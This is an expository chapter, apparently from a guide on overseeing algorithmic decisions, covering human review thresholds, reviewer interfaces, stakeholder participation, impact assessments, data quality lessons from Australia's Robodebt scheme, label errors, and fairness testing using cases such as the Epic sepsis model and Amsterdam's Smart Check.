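Adding a cost for each review to the threshold calculation gives a starting point for deciding which claims a person should review. If the reviewer is always right, a review is worthwhile when it costs less than both the expected cost of accusing the claimant and the expected cost of leaving the claim alone. With invented costs of 9 for a false accusation, 1 for a missed fraud and 0.3 for a review, the agency should review every claim with a fraud probability between 0.3 and about 0.97. Under the simple rule, it would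 have accused a claimant at 0.95 without a review. The range narrows if reviewers make mistakes, because each review is then worth less.

This works only where the model's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors. A garbled transcript can produce a low score with high confidence, so the employer should also refer cases with poor audio and a random sample of those that look easy. The hospital's arrangement had a similar gap, because a seriously ill patient with low predicted costs could fall below the 55th percentile, and then no doctor received a prompt.

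Ofqual had foreseen that its model would misjudge high achievers in schools with poor past results. An MP on the committee said they made up about 0.2 per cent of young people. Taylor said that identifying them properly took human judgment, so Ofqual left them to the appeals process. It was also exploring ways for exam boards to contact likely cases on results day. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that human review of individual results before results day had been limited, and considered the public concern about such cases predictable.

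The manager who has to staff the reviews should set the referral rule together with the reviewers, and record the rules they rejected and how many cases a day each would have produced. The statement "Uncertain cases receive human review" is true whether the rule sends a team five cases a day or 5,000.

### What the reviewer will see

The EDPS recommends showing reviewers a confidence score and a clear rationale for each output. Screen layout can also change what people think their job is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes co-design workshops with 12 people with experience of marking student tests, in four groups of three. The participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each. Most started by re-marking every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found inefficient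 and frustrating. One participant knew the task was oversight but fell back into old marking habits because of how the answers were laid out.

The groups then designed their own interfaces on paper. Two left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests, and one separated finding errors from fixing them. All four grouped or sorted the answers so that an overseer could start with the important ones, such as tests with zero or full marks. The researchers combined these ideas with theory on what makes work satisfying and effective to produce twelve considerations for designers. These include whether overseers understand their role, can see the effect of their interventions and have a manageable workload. Two groups wanted the AI to have a friendly character, in one case a dancing penguin, but the researchers warn that such a character could lead people to rely on the AI too much.

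Leaving out the accept button makes sense for someone who supervises a stream of marks and can step in, but not for a hiring manager who has to approve each rejection before it goes out. Comments from the workshops also suggest that an interface could favour one kind of error. One participant felt bad about taking points away, and another said that too many points do not hurt a student. If the screen highlights only students just below the pass mark, overseers will tend to find harsh marks and miss generous ones. An interface designer could therefore decide which error matters more without realising it.

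Faas and colleagues did not measure whether any prototype helped people catch more errors, so the twelve considerations are best read as ideas to test. Designers should choose among them with the people who will do the work, and keep the discarded prototypes and notes on how people used them. A reviewer who only checks the system against its specification can confirm that the confidence score appears on the screen but miss that everybody is ignoring it and marking the tests again.

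### Whether outsiders can change the design

Ofqual consulted far more people than most organisations would. It received over 12,000 responses, and its external advisory group included academics, a headteacher and an exam board researcher. The group advised on which model to choose, according to Ozga and colleagues, which somewhat qualifies the EDPS's criticism that it could not alter the algorithm's application. (One of those colleagues, Baird, belonged to the group, so this is partly an insider's account.) But the minister had already fixed the aim. A separate standing group that included academic experts on assessment did not meet while Ofqual was developing the algorithm.

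The Royal Statistical Society offered two of its fellows as independent members. Ofqual asked for a confidentiality agreement that, as the society read it, would have stopped them commenting on the final model for some years. The society's president and vice-president, Ashby and Witherspoon, wrote that they had queried the terms and never received an official response. Ofqual (2020) disputed this and said it had replied on 3 July with assurances about the contract's purpose. The fellows never joined. The society objected that the model treated teachers' rankings of students as free of error. It also said Ofqual should have published in advance the options it had considered, the evidence for each, including the uncertainty, and a justification of the trade-offs.

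Some people who responded to the consultation had warned about high achievers in weak schools. Those cases featured heavily in the coverage after Ofqual released its results on 13 August. Four days later the government abandoned the algorithm and used the teachers' grades. The share of top grades rose from 25.2 to about 37.7 per cent, the largest increase in at least 20 years. Public objections changed the design only after students had their results, when a change was more disruptive than it would have been during the consultation.

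In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to take part, keeps control of the decisions and then cites their involvement as a sign of legitimacy. They add that taking part is work and often goes unpaid.

Defenders of participation reply that affected people are the best source of historical context and of input on hard ethical questions. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus make this argument in a 2020 *Nature* comment, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint for students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Kusner and Loftus praise the statistician Kristian Lum for inviting people who had been through bail decisions to speak at research conferences. This shows that participation can be informative, but a conference talk gives the speaker no control over a bail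 algorithm.

The other reply is to hand over some control. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee and colleagues worked with a food charity whose donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations each built a model of how they would allocate donations. The models then voted on where the food should go. The researchers reported that this made the process and the distribution fairer. However, a charity with a few partner groups is a much easier setting than a national exam system.

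Affected people also disagree with each other. Generous grades in 2020 helped that year's students and hurt later applicants for the same university places. Somebody accountable still has to decide, so a veto for every group is unrealistic. Participants can reasonably expect to be heard before the aim is fixed, and to get a written reason when the decision goes against them. An organisation that wants to answer the charge of participation-washing should list the changes it made because of objections, since the number of responses is very weak evidence.

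### Whether impact assessments change or stop projects

In an impact assessment, an organisation writes down a system's likely effects before using it. Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, from private organisations that provide public services, and from companies that use high-risk AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer with the video-interview system would be exempt. Organisations covered by the article must describe who could be affected, the specific risks, the human oversight measures and what they will do if things go wrong, and they must notify the regulator of the results. They do not need the regulator's approval, and the article does not oblige them to abandon the project if the risks are high.

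The EU has postponed Article 27 along with other duties, so there is no record of its effects yet. Its timing also limits what it can do, because the duty falls on deployers, who will often be buying a finished product long after its developer chose the target and the proxy.

Canada's federal government has more experience with impact assessments. Its departments must complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places a system on one of four levels. At the upper two levels, a person must make the final decision, and a system at the top level also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The score therefore has consequences that an Article 27 assessment does not.

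A department can also lower a system's impact score by 15 per cent if it earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for its safeguards. For example, a system with a score of 54 per cent would drop from Level III to Level II, where the rules no longer require a person to make the final decision. The points come from the department's own answers, so the reduction could encourage it to add real safeguards, or just to describe its existing ones more generously.

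There seems to be no well-documented case of a Canadian project that stopped because of its score. This is weaker evidence against the questionnaire than it may seem, because departments publish assessments for systems they are putting into service. A project dropped early might leave no public record, and if a department improved a design partway through, the published assessment would show only the improved version. Amsterdam did publicly drop a welfare-fraud model, but only after a live pilot. Canada could make its assessments much easier to judge by publishing the first and last versions of each, along with a list of withdrawn projects.

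## How people check the quality of data

A well-chosen target will still mislead people if the records behind it are wrong, or if they are accurate but don't describe what the decision depends on. Whether data is good enough therefore depends on how an organisation wants to use it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the calculated debt could be wrong even when the tax figure behind it was correct to the dollar.

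### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian Department of Human Services scheme to recover benefits from people who appeared to have under-reported their earnings. It started with pilots in 2015 and ran for about four years. The software used fixed rules rather than a model trained on data, but a trained model could rely on the same mistaken assumption. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of that report's overview.

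For years before Robodebt, the department compared tax records with recipients' declarations and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch was still unexplained, required employers to supply more exact pay details. Under Robodebt, the department planned to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, mostly online and with as little staff involvement as possible.

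By law, a recipient's benefit depended on actual income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only totals from employers, often for a whole year. If the recipient confirmed the total online or did not reply, the system divided it evenly across the fortnights of the period the employer had given.

Suppose a student earns A$13,000 over 13 fortnights of work, then studies and receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She truthfully declares no income while she is studying. Averaging spreads the A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the system treats her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. If her benefit starts to fall at a lower income than that, the system calculates that she owes money for all 13. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission explained in Austaxpolicy that assuming stable earnings suits students especially badly because the tax year and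 the academic year do not coincide.

A recipient could correct the figure only by finding the missing details herself, sometimes for work done five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could have expected averaging to decide most cases. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

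The Royal Commission called "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm, in a passage quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The compliance officers had contributed the ability to demand pay details that the tax data lacked. In a manual version of the scheme that the department also ran in 2015, staff still relied on the tax totals when a recipient did not answer. Putting a person back into the process would not have helped much if they had the same totals and no duty to ask for better data.

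In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, a separate department, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), one official intentionally misled Department of Social Services staff during the drafting, and another misled the Ombudsman, who cleared the scheme in 2017. The government stopped relying on averaging alone after its Solicitor-General advised in 2019 that aspects of the process broke social security law. It cancelled the debts and repaid what it had collected. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a settlement under which the government will pay a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

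### What quality means for a particular use

Many of Robodebt's tax totals would have passed a check against employers' returns, so a reviewer needed to check more than accuracy, including whether the organisation was allowed to use the data. Accounting Times reported that the Royal Commission also cast doubt on the legality of data exchanges with the tax office, the ATO (*Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*).

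The table applies six questions to the scheme. In the second row, a label is the answer attached to an example that a model learns from, such as "fraud" or "no fraud".

| Quality | Question for the reviewer | What went wrong in Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate records | Does each entry match what happened? | The system sometimes failed to match an employer's name and counted the same earnings twice. |
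| Valid labels and measures | Does the field measure what the decision depends on? | Annual income took the place of fortnightly income. |
| Coverage | Does the data fit everyone the system will affect? | Even averages suited people with steady pay and misjudged those with irregular work. |
| Known gaps | What is missing, and what has someone put in its place? | Averages filled in for the actual pay of people who did not reply. |
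| Lawful origin | May the organisation use this data for this purpose? | Nobody had settled whether the exchange of tax data was lawful. |
| Currency | Is the data recent enough? | Letters went to addresses that could be years out of date. |

Invalid measures are probably the easiest of these faults to miss, because no single entry looks wrong. Health spending failed in this way as a proxy for health need.

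### What Article 10 of the AI Act asks for

Article 10 covers many of the same points for high-risk systems. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires providers to have suitable practices for matters including the origin of the data, labelling and cleaning, possible biases, and gaps. Providers must also address "the formulation of assumptions" about what the data is supposed to measure, which is where averaging would have had to appear. The data sets must be relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". A recital of the Act extends these criteria to the labels.

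The first draft of the law required data to be free of errors, without the words "to the best extent possible", and the short summary above the official text still omits them. Those words matter because nobody can confirm that data is free of errors without knowing what it will be used for. For example, the student's A$13,000 is free of errors for a tax assessment but badly wrong as a guide to what she earned in March.

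Sampling cannot prove that a dataset has no errors. If a team checks 200 randomly chosen records and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), or about 1,500 errors in a set of 100,000 records. A useful account of the check would include which kinds of error the team looked for, how many it found and in which groups, and why the system can tolerate them.

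Article 10 covers only the data that providers use to train, validate and test a system, or only the test data if the system involves no training. Robodebt's faulty figures, however, entered while the system was running. Article 26 comes closer to addressing that problem because it requires deployers to check their input data, so a data review should include live inputs as well.

### A data review, step by step

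Suppose a benefits agency wants to train a fraud model on 100,000 past claims. The data review needs a data engineer, a caseworker who has handled such claims, and a manager with the power to stop the project.

People checking data quality start by tracing each field back to who entered it, when and for what purpose. A field called "income" may hold an annual figure. The label "fraud" may mean only that an official once raised a debt, which would include honest mistakes and debts that a tribunal later cancelled. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends a version of this step, in which the agencies document the basis for the assumptions and inputs behind new compliance measures, including their data sources.

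Then they read perhaps fifty complete files with the caseworker. She may know that officials type a zero when a payslip is missing, so a missing payslip looks like no income in the spreadsheet. Reading the raw material can also reveal shortcuts that a model might learn. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited 400,000 scanned pages that researchers use to test document-sorting software. The pages came from lawsuits against tobacco companies, and 92 per cent carried identification codes, which anybody who looked at a few dozen pages would have seen. A program that received only features of these codes sorted the documents into 16 categories with 69 per cent accuracy.

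Next, two people independently relabel a random sample of 200 claims without seeing the original labels. The sample has to be random because checking only suspicious cases would provide little information about the rest. If 20 of the 200 original labels are wrong, the error rate in the whole set is probably between 6 and 14 per cent.

The team then compares error rates by group. An overall rate of 4 per cent could consist of 3 per cent among the nine in ten claimants with steady jobs and 13 per cent among the one in ten with casual work. A sample of 200 would include only about 20 casual workers, too few to show this reliably, so the team should draw extra ones. It should compare missing data in the same way. If casual workers' files more often lack payslips, then deleting incomplete files would remove the very people whom the model is most likely to misjudge. (Whether the finished system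 performs worse for them is a separate test.)

Finally, the manager has to decide whether to fix the data, restrict its use or abandon it. She should decide what error rate she would accept before she sees the results, because once a launch date is set she may be tempted to accept almost any rate. Fixing the data makes sense if the right values exist somewhere and the agency can afford to get them, as Australia's compliance officers did when they wrote to employers. Restricting its use can mean leaving some groups to human caseworkers, or using the data for a more modest purpose. For example, annual tax totals were a reasonable way to choose which files an officer should open. But cleaning the data will not help if the records do not contain what the model is supposed to learn. A record that an official raised a debt does not show whether the claimant meant to deceive, even after every typing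 error has been corrected.

The best evidence of such a review is a list of the fields the team dropped, the labels it corrected and the groups it excluded. An agency that buys a finished system will rarely see the training data, but it can ask the provider for the relabelling results and carry out the same steps on its own inputs.

### When two people label the same records

Suppose the two people in the review mark each of the 200 claims as suspicious or not, with these invented results:

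| | Second person: yes | Second person: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First person: yes** | 20 | 15 |
| **First person: no** | 15 | 150 |

They agree on 170 of the 200 claims, or 85 per cent. That sounds good, but most claims are unremarkable, and two people who said "no" nearly every time would agree often without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

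**κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)**

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.85, and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance. Each person says yes to 35 claims, or 17.5 per cent, and no to 82.5 per cent. If they gave out those answers at random, both would say yes with probability 0.175 × 0.175 ≈ 0.031, and both would say no with probability 0.825 × 0.825 ≈ 0.681. So p_e is about 0.711, and

κ ≈ (0.85 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711) ≈ 0.48

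A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These two people achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Of the 50 claims that at least one of them found suspicious, they agreed on only 20.

The two people may have disagreed because the category is unclear, not because one of them was careless. One may count a late payslip as suspicious, while the other wants to see a contradiction between documents. The agency can check by having them go through the 30 disputed claims together and give their reasons. If most of the disputes concern late payslips, the agency needs a rule about them. The two can then label a fresh sample under the new rule, and a higher kappa would suggest that the unclear definition caused the disagreement. If experienced caseworkers still disagree, a model trained on their labels will learn a distinction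 that does not exist in practice, and the agency should consider dropping the category.

Kappa depends on how common each answer is. If the two had agreed on 100 yeses and 70 noes, with the same 30 disputes, agreement would still be 85 per cent but kappa would be about 0.69. A fixed pass mark for all data sets is therefore a poor idea. Kappa also measures consistency rather than truth, so two recruiters who share a prejudice could reach a perfect 1. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that labelling errors can lead to wrong conclusions even when accuracy and agreement are high.

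### Label errors in widely used data sets

Checking data is slow and has brought people little credit. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and several African countries about high-stakes uses such as cancer detection and lending. They concluded that data was the most undervalued part of AI, and described "data cascades", in which early problems with data compound and cause trouble much later. *CroissantMiner* (2026) cites their finding that 92 per cent of the practitioners had experienced a cascade. The group interviewed was fairly small, so this figure does not establish how common cascades are in general.

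Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, counted labelling mistakes in ten standard test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged doubtful labels, and five paid workers examined each one, or each one in a sample for the two data sets with the most flagged labels. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15 per cent for handwritten digits to about 10 per cent for quick sketches. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the labels the algorithm had not flagged.

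Workers checking labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, confirmed 2,916 errors, but a majority agreed on a single replacement label for only 1,428. In the rest, they saw both suggested objects, saw neither, or could not agree. So for about half of the confirmed errors, it was not obvious what "free of errors" would mean.

Wrong labels in a test set can lead an organisation to choose the worse system, because larger models are better at reproducing the labelling mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on the original test sets. But they calculated that, on ImageNet with corrected labels, a smaller model would outperform a larger one if the share of mislabelled examples rose by 6 per cent.

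The 2026 audit of scanned documents found worse problems. Larson and Leach reviewed all 400,000 documents and judged about 10.5 per cent of the labels wrong, with rates ranging from 1.5 per cent for résumés to 31.3 per cent for letters. The best published system has a reported error rate of 1.2 per cent, about a ninth of the error rate in the labels researchers use to score it. The creators of the data set had never published definitions of its categories, so Larson and Leach had to write some before they could count errors. They also found sensitive personal data in nearly 16,000 documents, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers, which checking the labels alone would not have revealed.

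### Labels made by machines

Language models can now do much of the data labelling. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) reviews studies in which they match or beat paid crowdworkers on many fairly objective tasks, such as picking out names in a text.

AI judges seem much less dependable for finding mistakes in existing labels, so if they flag none, that is weak evidence that the labels are correct. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) had two AI judges examine sets of difficult images, and counted a label as wrong if both judges said so. In one comparison with human annotations, 32 per cent of the labels were wrong. The judges flagged 17 per cent, and about three-quarters of their flags were correct, so they found only 40 per cent of the errors. In a separate check of 140 images, about 14 had wrong labels, and the judges found one of them.

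Machine errors can also be systematic. Tired people make scattered mistakes that partly cancel out, but a language model that misreads a dialect may make the same mistake in every record, and a bigger sample will not remove the error. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, concludes from earlier research that people need to validate machine labels, although human judgment is also biased.

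Seeing a model's answer first can anchor the people checking data. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what a text reveals about its speaker, annotators therefore saw the model's answer only after giving their own. The comparison then helped catch mistakes by both the annotators and the model. The model had correctly identified some examples that people had missed, such as an Italian speaker's remark that something did not look vegetarian.

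### Datasheets, and how completely people fill them in

In 2021 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every data set should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. Its 57 questions include why and how people collected the data, how they labelled it, which uses it suits and who maintains it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also recording how anyone filled in missing values and what the filled-in cells now mean. For Robodebt, that record would have shown that some fortnightly incomes were averages rather than reported pay.

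The download pages of most public data sets lack much of the information that belongs in a datasheet. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025; first published in 2023) checked the pages of 100 popular data sets against a list based largely on the datasheet questions. Very few pages had more than half of the information. While 62 per cent listed recommended uses for the data, only 2 per cent listed uses to avoid. Among data sets about people, 5 per cent had information on consent. None of the 100 pages included an analysis of how the data might affect the people in it. The study did not count research papers, which may contain some of the missing details.

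*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) covers 7,433 documentation pages, or "dataset cards", on Hugging Face, a large public repository. All five recommended sections were present for 86.0 per cent of the 100 most downloaded data sets, compared with 7.9 per cent of those that nobody had downloaded. However, the study identified sections with a program that looked for their titles, which are much easier to supply than the information that belongs under them. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined the contents of 321 cards on the same site and found that only 18 per cent documented who had produced the source data.

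Even a complete datasheet only describes data and does not evaluate it, as *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) points out. The people who fill one in may also have little to gain from doing it well. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites research that found a lack of organisational incentives. Software that extracts documentation automatically should leave fewer fields blank, but it could fill them in without anyone having looked at the data.

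Reviewers can learn more from a datasheet by checking each statement in it. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) did this for Hausa, Swahili and French data sets in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, comparing the documentation with the tables in the data sets' papers and the contents of the files. They found that some text described as the work of native speakers was machine-translated from English. In one project that processed Swahili and Hausa in the same way, the Swahili material comfortably met the project's standard for translation quality, but part of the Hausa material fell below it. A single figure for the whole collection could have hidden this difference.

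## Testing what a system does to people, before and after launch

Outcome testing means running the finished system and counting what happens to people, for example how many honest claimants it sends to investigators and whether most of them come from one group. An organisation has to do this to find out how the system will treat people, because even clean, well-documented data does not show it. Testing usually starts with cheap tests that cannot hurt anyone and moves to more expensive ones that might harm people.

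*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out six stages for tools that help doctors choose heart-rhythm drugs, from tests on old records to surveillance after launch. The five tests below cover similar stages for most organisations.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open | A result that should stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data: the team runs the system on past cases it kept out of training | Whether scores match recorded outcomes, overall and by group | Whether the records are right and new cases look like old ones | The system misses far more qualified people in one group |
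| Silent running: the system scores live cases beside the existing process, and staff cannot see the scores | Whether it copes with current cases and missing inputs | What staff would do with the scores | It flags many more people than staff do and finds no more errors |
| Limited pilot: staff act on the output in a small number of real cases | How staff respond, and how much work it makes | Rare harms and small differences between groups | Wrongful investigations exceed the agreed limit |
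| Randomised trial: chance decides which cases go through the system | Whether the system changes what happens to people | Other places and later versions | The trial cannot rule out an unacceptable rise in harm |
| Monitoring after launch | Whether results get worse over time | What would have happened without the system | Results cross a limit and nobody can explain why |

Before each test, people have to decide which harms count, which groups to compare, what result would stop the launch and who can enforce that. In a benefits agency, the head should choose which harms to count after hearing from claimants. A data scientist deciding alone will tend to count what is in the database, which probably doesn't include the weeks a family spent waiting for a delayed payment. The groups should include those that discrimination law protects and any that the data review found were poorly covered,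 such as casual workers.

As in the data review, the agency should decide before anyone sees the numbers what result would make it stop. It should give the power to enforce that decision to someone who is not responsible for launching on time. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends moving to a pilot only after the system has met its success criteria, a human has explicitly approved the move, and the organisation has tested a fallback. The fallback is easy to neglect, but an agency that has already reassigned its caseworkers will find it hard to switch the system off.

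### Past records: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, a US company that sells hospital record software, developed a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model when University of Michigan researchers tested it on their own hospital's records for *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

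The study covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7 per cent. At the alert threshold examined, the model gave an alert in 18 per cent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients an alert could have helped most. Only about 12 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case.

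The usual measure of such a model's performance is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team got 0.63.

The gap came largely from the definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting signs that a doctor is already worried. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official US ones and excluded scores from after a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used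 a definition that was not clinically meaningful.

A test on held-out data inherits any flaws in the labels. It also reveals little about live conditions. The editorial *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* points out that past records cannot show whether a model's inputs will be available when a clinician needs the prediction.

### The impact ratio and error rates by group

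The AUC covers all patients together, so testers also need to compare groups. The simplest comparison is the impact ratio used in New York City's audits of hiring tools, which divides a group's selection rate by that of the group selected at the highest rate. As a rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a possible disparity.

Error rates by group compare the tool's choices with whether each person is actually qualified. The miss rate (or false negative rate) is the share of qualified people whom the tool rejects. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it selects. The table shows an invented example with two groups of 500 applicants.

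| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Applicants the tool selects | 100 | 90 |
| Qualified applicants among them | 90 | 45 |
| Selection rate | 100/500 = 20% | 90/500 = 18% |
| Miss rate | 110/200 = 55% | 155/200 = 77.5% |
| False positive rate | 10/300 = 3.3% | 45/300 = 15% |
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 90% | 50% |

The impact ratio is 18/20 = 0.90, which passes the 0.8 rule. Yet a qualified applicant in group A has a 45 per cent chance of selection, while an equally qualified applicant in group B has half that chance. The ratio does not reflect this gap because it is calculated without regard to qualifications. The employer could raise the ratio to 1.00 by picking ten more people from group B at random, only about four of whom would be qualified.

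### Why fairness measures conflict

In that example, 40 per cent of each group is qualified, but the tool is worse at identifying qualified applicants in group B. A tool that was as accurate for group B as for group A would do better on every row of the table. The measures conflict unavoidably only when what the tool is meant to detect is more common in one group than in the other.

A tool can perform equally well for two groups on some measures and still wrongly flag people in one group more often. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agency checks 500 claims from casual workers, of which 200 contain errors, and 500 from salaried workers, of which 100 do. In both groups, its tool catches 80 per cent of the errors and 80 per cent of its flags are right. It flags 200 claims from casual workers and 100 from salaried workers. Of these, 40 are wrong flags among the 300 correct claims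 from casual workers, and 20 are wrong flags among the 400 from salaried workers. The false positive rates are therefore 13.3 per cent and 5 per cent, so a casual worker with a correct claim is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as a salaried worker with one.

The general relationship follows from counting. Let *p* be the share of a group's claims that contain errors, *c* the share of those errors that the tool catches, and *v* the share of its flags that are right. For a group of *N* claims, the correct flags number *p* × *c* × *N*, and there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong flags for each correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*) × *N* correct claims gives

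**false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *c* × (1 − *v*)/*v***

If *c* and *v* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool never flags wrongly or catches nothing. Better engineering can shrink the gap but cannot remove it while the tool still makes mistakes.

Amsterdam had this problem with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version.

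| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest that the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests the opposite. The figures imply that about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants in this data and 60 per cent of the others warranted investigation, and a difference like this makes the measures conflict. But investigators made those judgments, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, so some of the difference may come from the investigators rather than the applicants.

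Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was a reasonable political judgment for a city whose investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. It is mathematically impossible to equalise all the measures at once, but where a tool is inaccurate for one group, as in the hiring example, better data on that group can improve several measures together. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the conflict when it says that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

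### Outcomes that nobody sees

An employer using the hiring tool in the example could not fill in the whole table. If it hired everyone the tool selected, it would learn within a year or so that 10 recruits from group A and 45 from group B could not do the job. But its records would not show the tool's most serious fault, the rejection of 110 qualified people from group A and 155 from group B, because those people would be working elsewhere. Lenders have the same problem with the people they refuse, and benefits agencies with claims they never investigate.

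The most direct remedy is to ignore the score for a random sample. The employer could interview 200 randomly chosen rejected applicants from each group, without showing interviewers the scores. If the interviews are accurate, about 55 from group A and 76 from group B would be qualified, which is enough to show that the tool is missing more qualified people in group B. This takes interview time, and in a benefits agency it means investigating some people nobody suspects. A senior manager has to decide whether the knowledge is worth that, and should keep the checks on those people as light as possible.

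Missing outcomes also distort what a model learns. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations, mostly of people whom somebody already suspected. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in the ordinary process. A model trained on such cases will tend to overestimate risk for everyone else.

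### The outcome test for discrimination

Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, proposed a test for discrimination that needs no information about the people who were turned down. If a bank demands more of applicants from one group, the members of that group who do get loans should default less often than other borrowers. In investigations, discrimination lowers the standard instead of raising it, so if checks on one group find errors less often, the agency is probably investigating that group on weaker evidence.

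The outcome test is attractive because organisations usually have the data for it, but it can give the wrong answer. In the hiring example, 90 per cent of the people selected from group A are qualified, compared with only 50 per cent of those selected from group B. Under the outcome test, this difference would mean that the tool holds group A to a higher standard and discriminates against it, even though qualified people in group B are half as likely to be selected as qualified people in group A.

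The known flaw in the test goes by the name of inframarginality. Becker's argument concerns people at the margin, who only just cleared the bar, while the data gives an average over everybody who cleared it, including those far above. Suppose an agency investigates every claim with at least a 50 per cent chance of containing an error, whoever made it. These figures are invented:

- Among salaried workers, 100 of the investigated claims have a 90 per cent chance of error and 100 have a 55 per cent chance. Investigators find about 145 errors in 200 claims, or 72.5 per cent.
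- Among casual workers, 20 claims have a 90 per cent chance and 180 have a 55 per cent chance. Investigators find about 117 errors in 200 claims, or 58.5 per cent.

The outcome test would find discrimination against casual workers, although the agency applied the same bar to both groups. The test can also miss real discrimination. Suppose the agency lowers the bar to 45 per cent for casual workers only, and investigates 160 of their claims with a 95 per cent chance of error and 40 with a 45 per cent chance. Investigators find errors in 85 per cent of these 200 claims. The agency is investigating 40 people it would have left alone if they had been on a salary, yet the 85 per cent rate looks like leniency towards casual workers.

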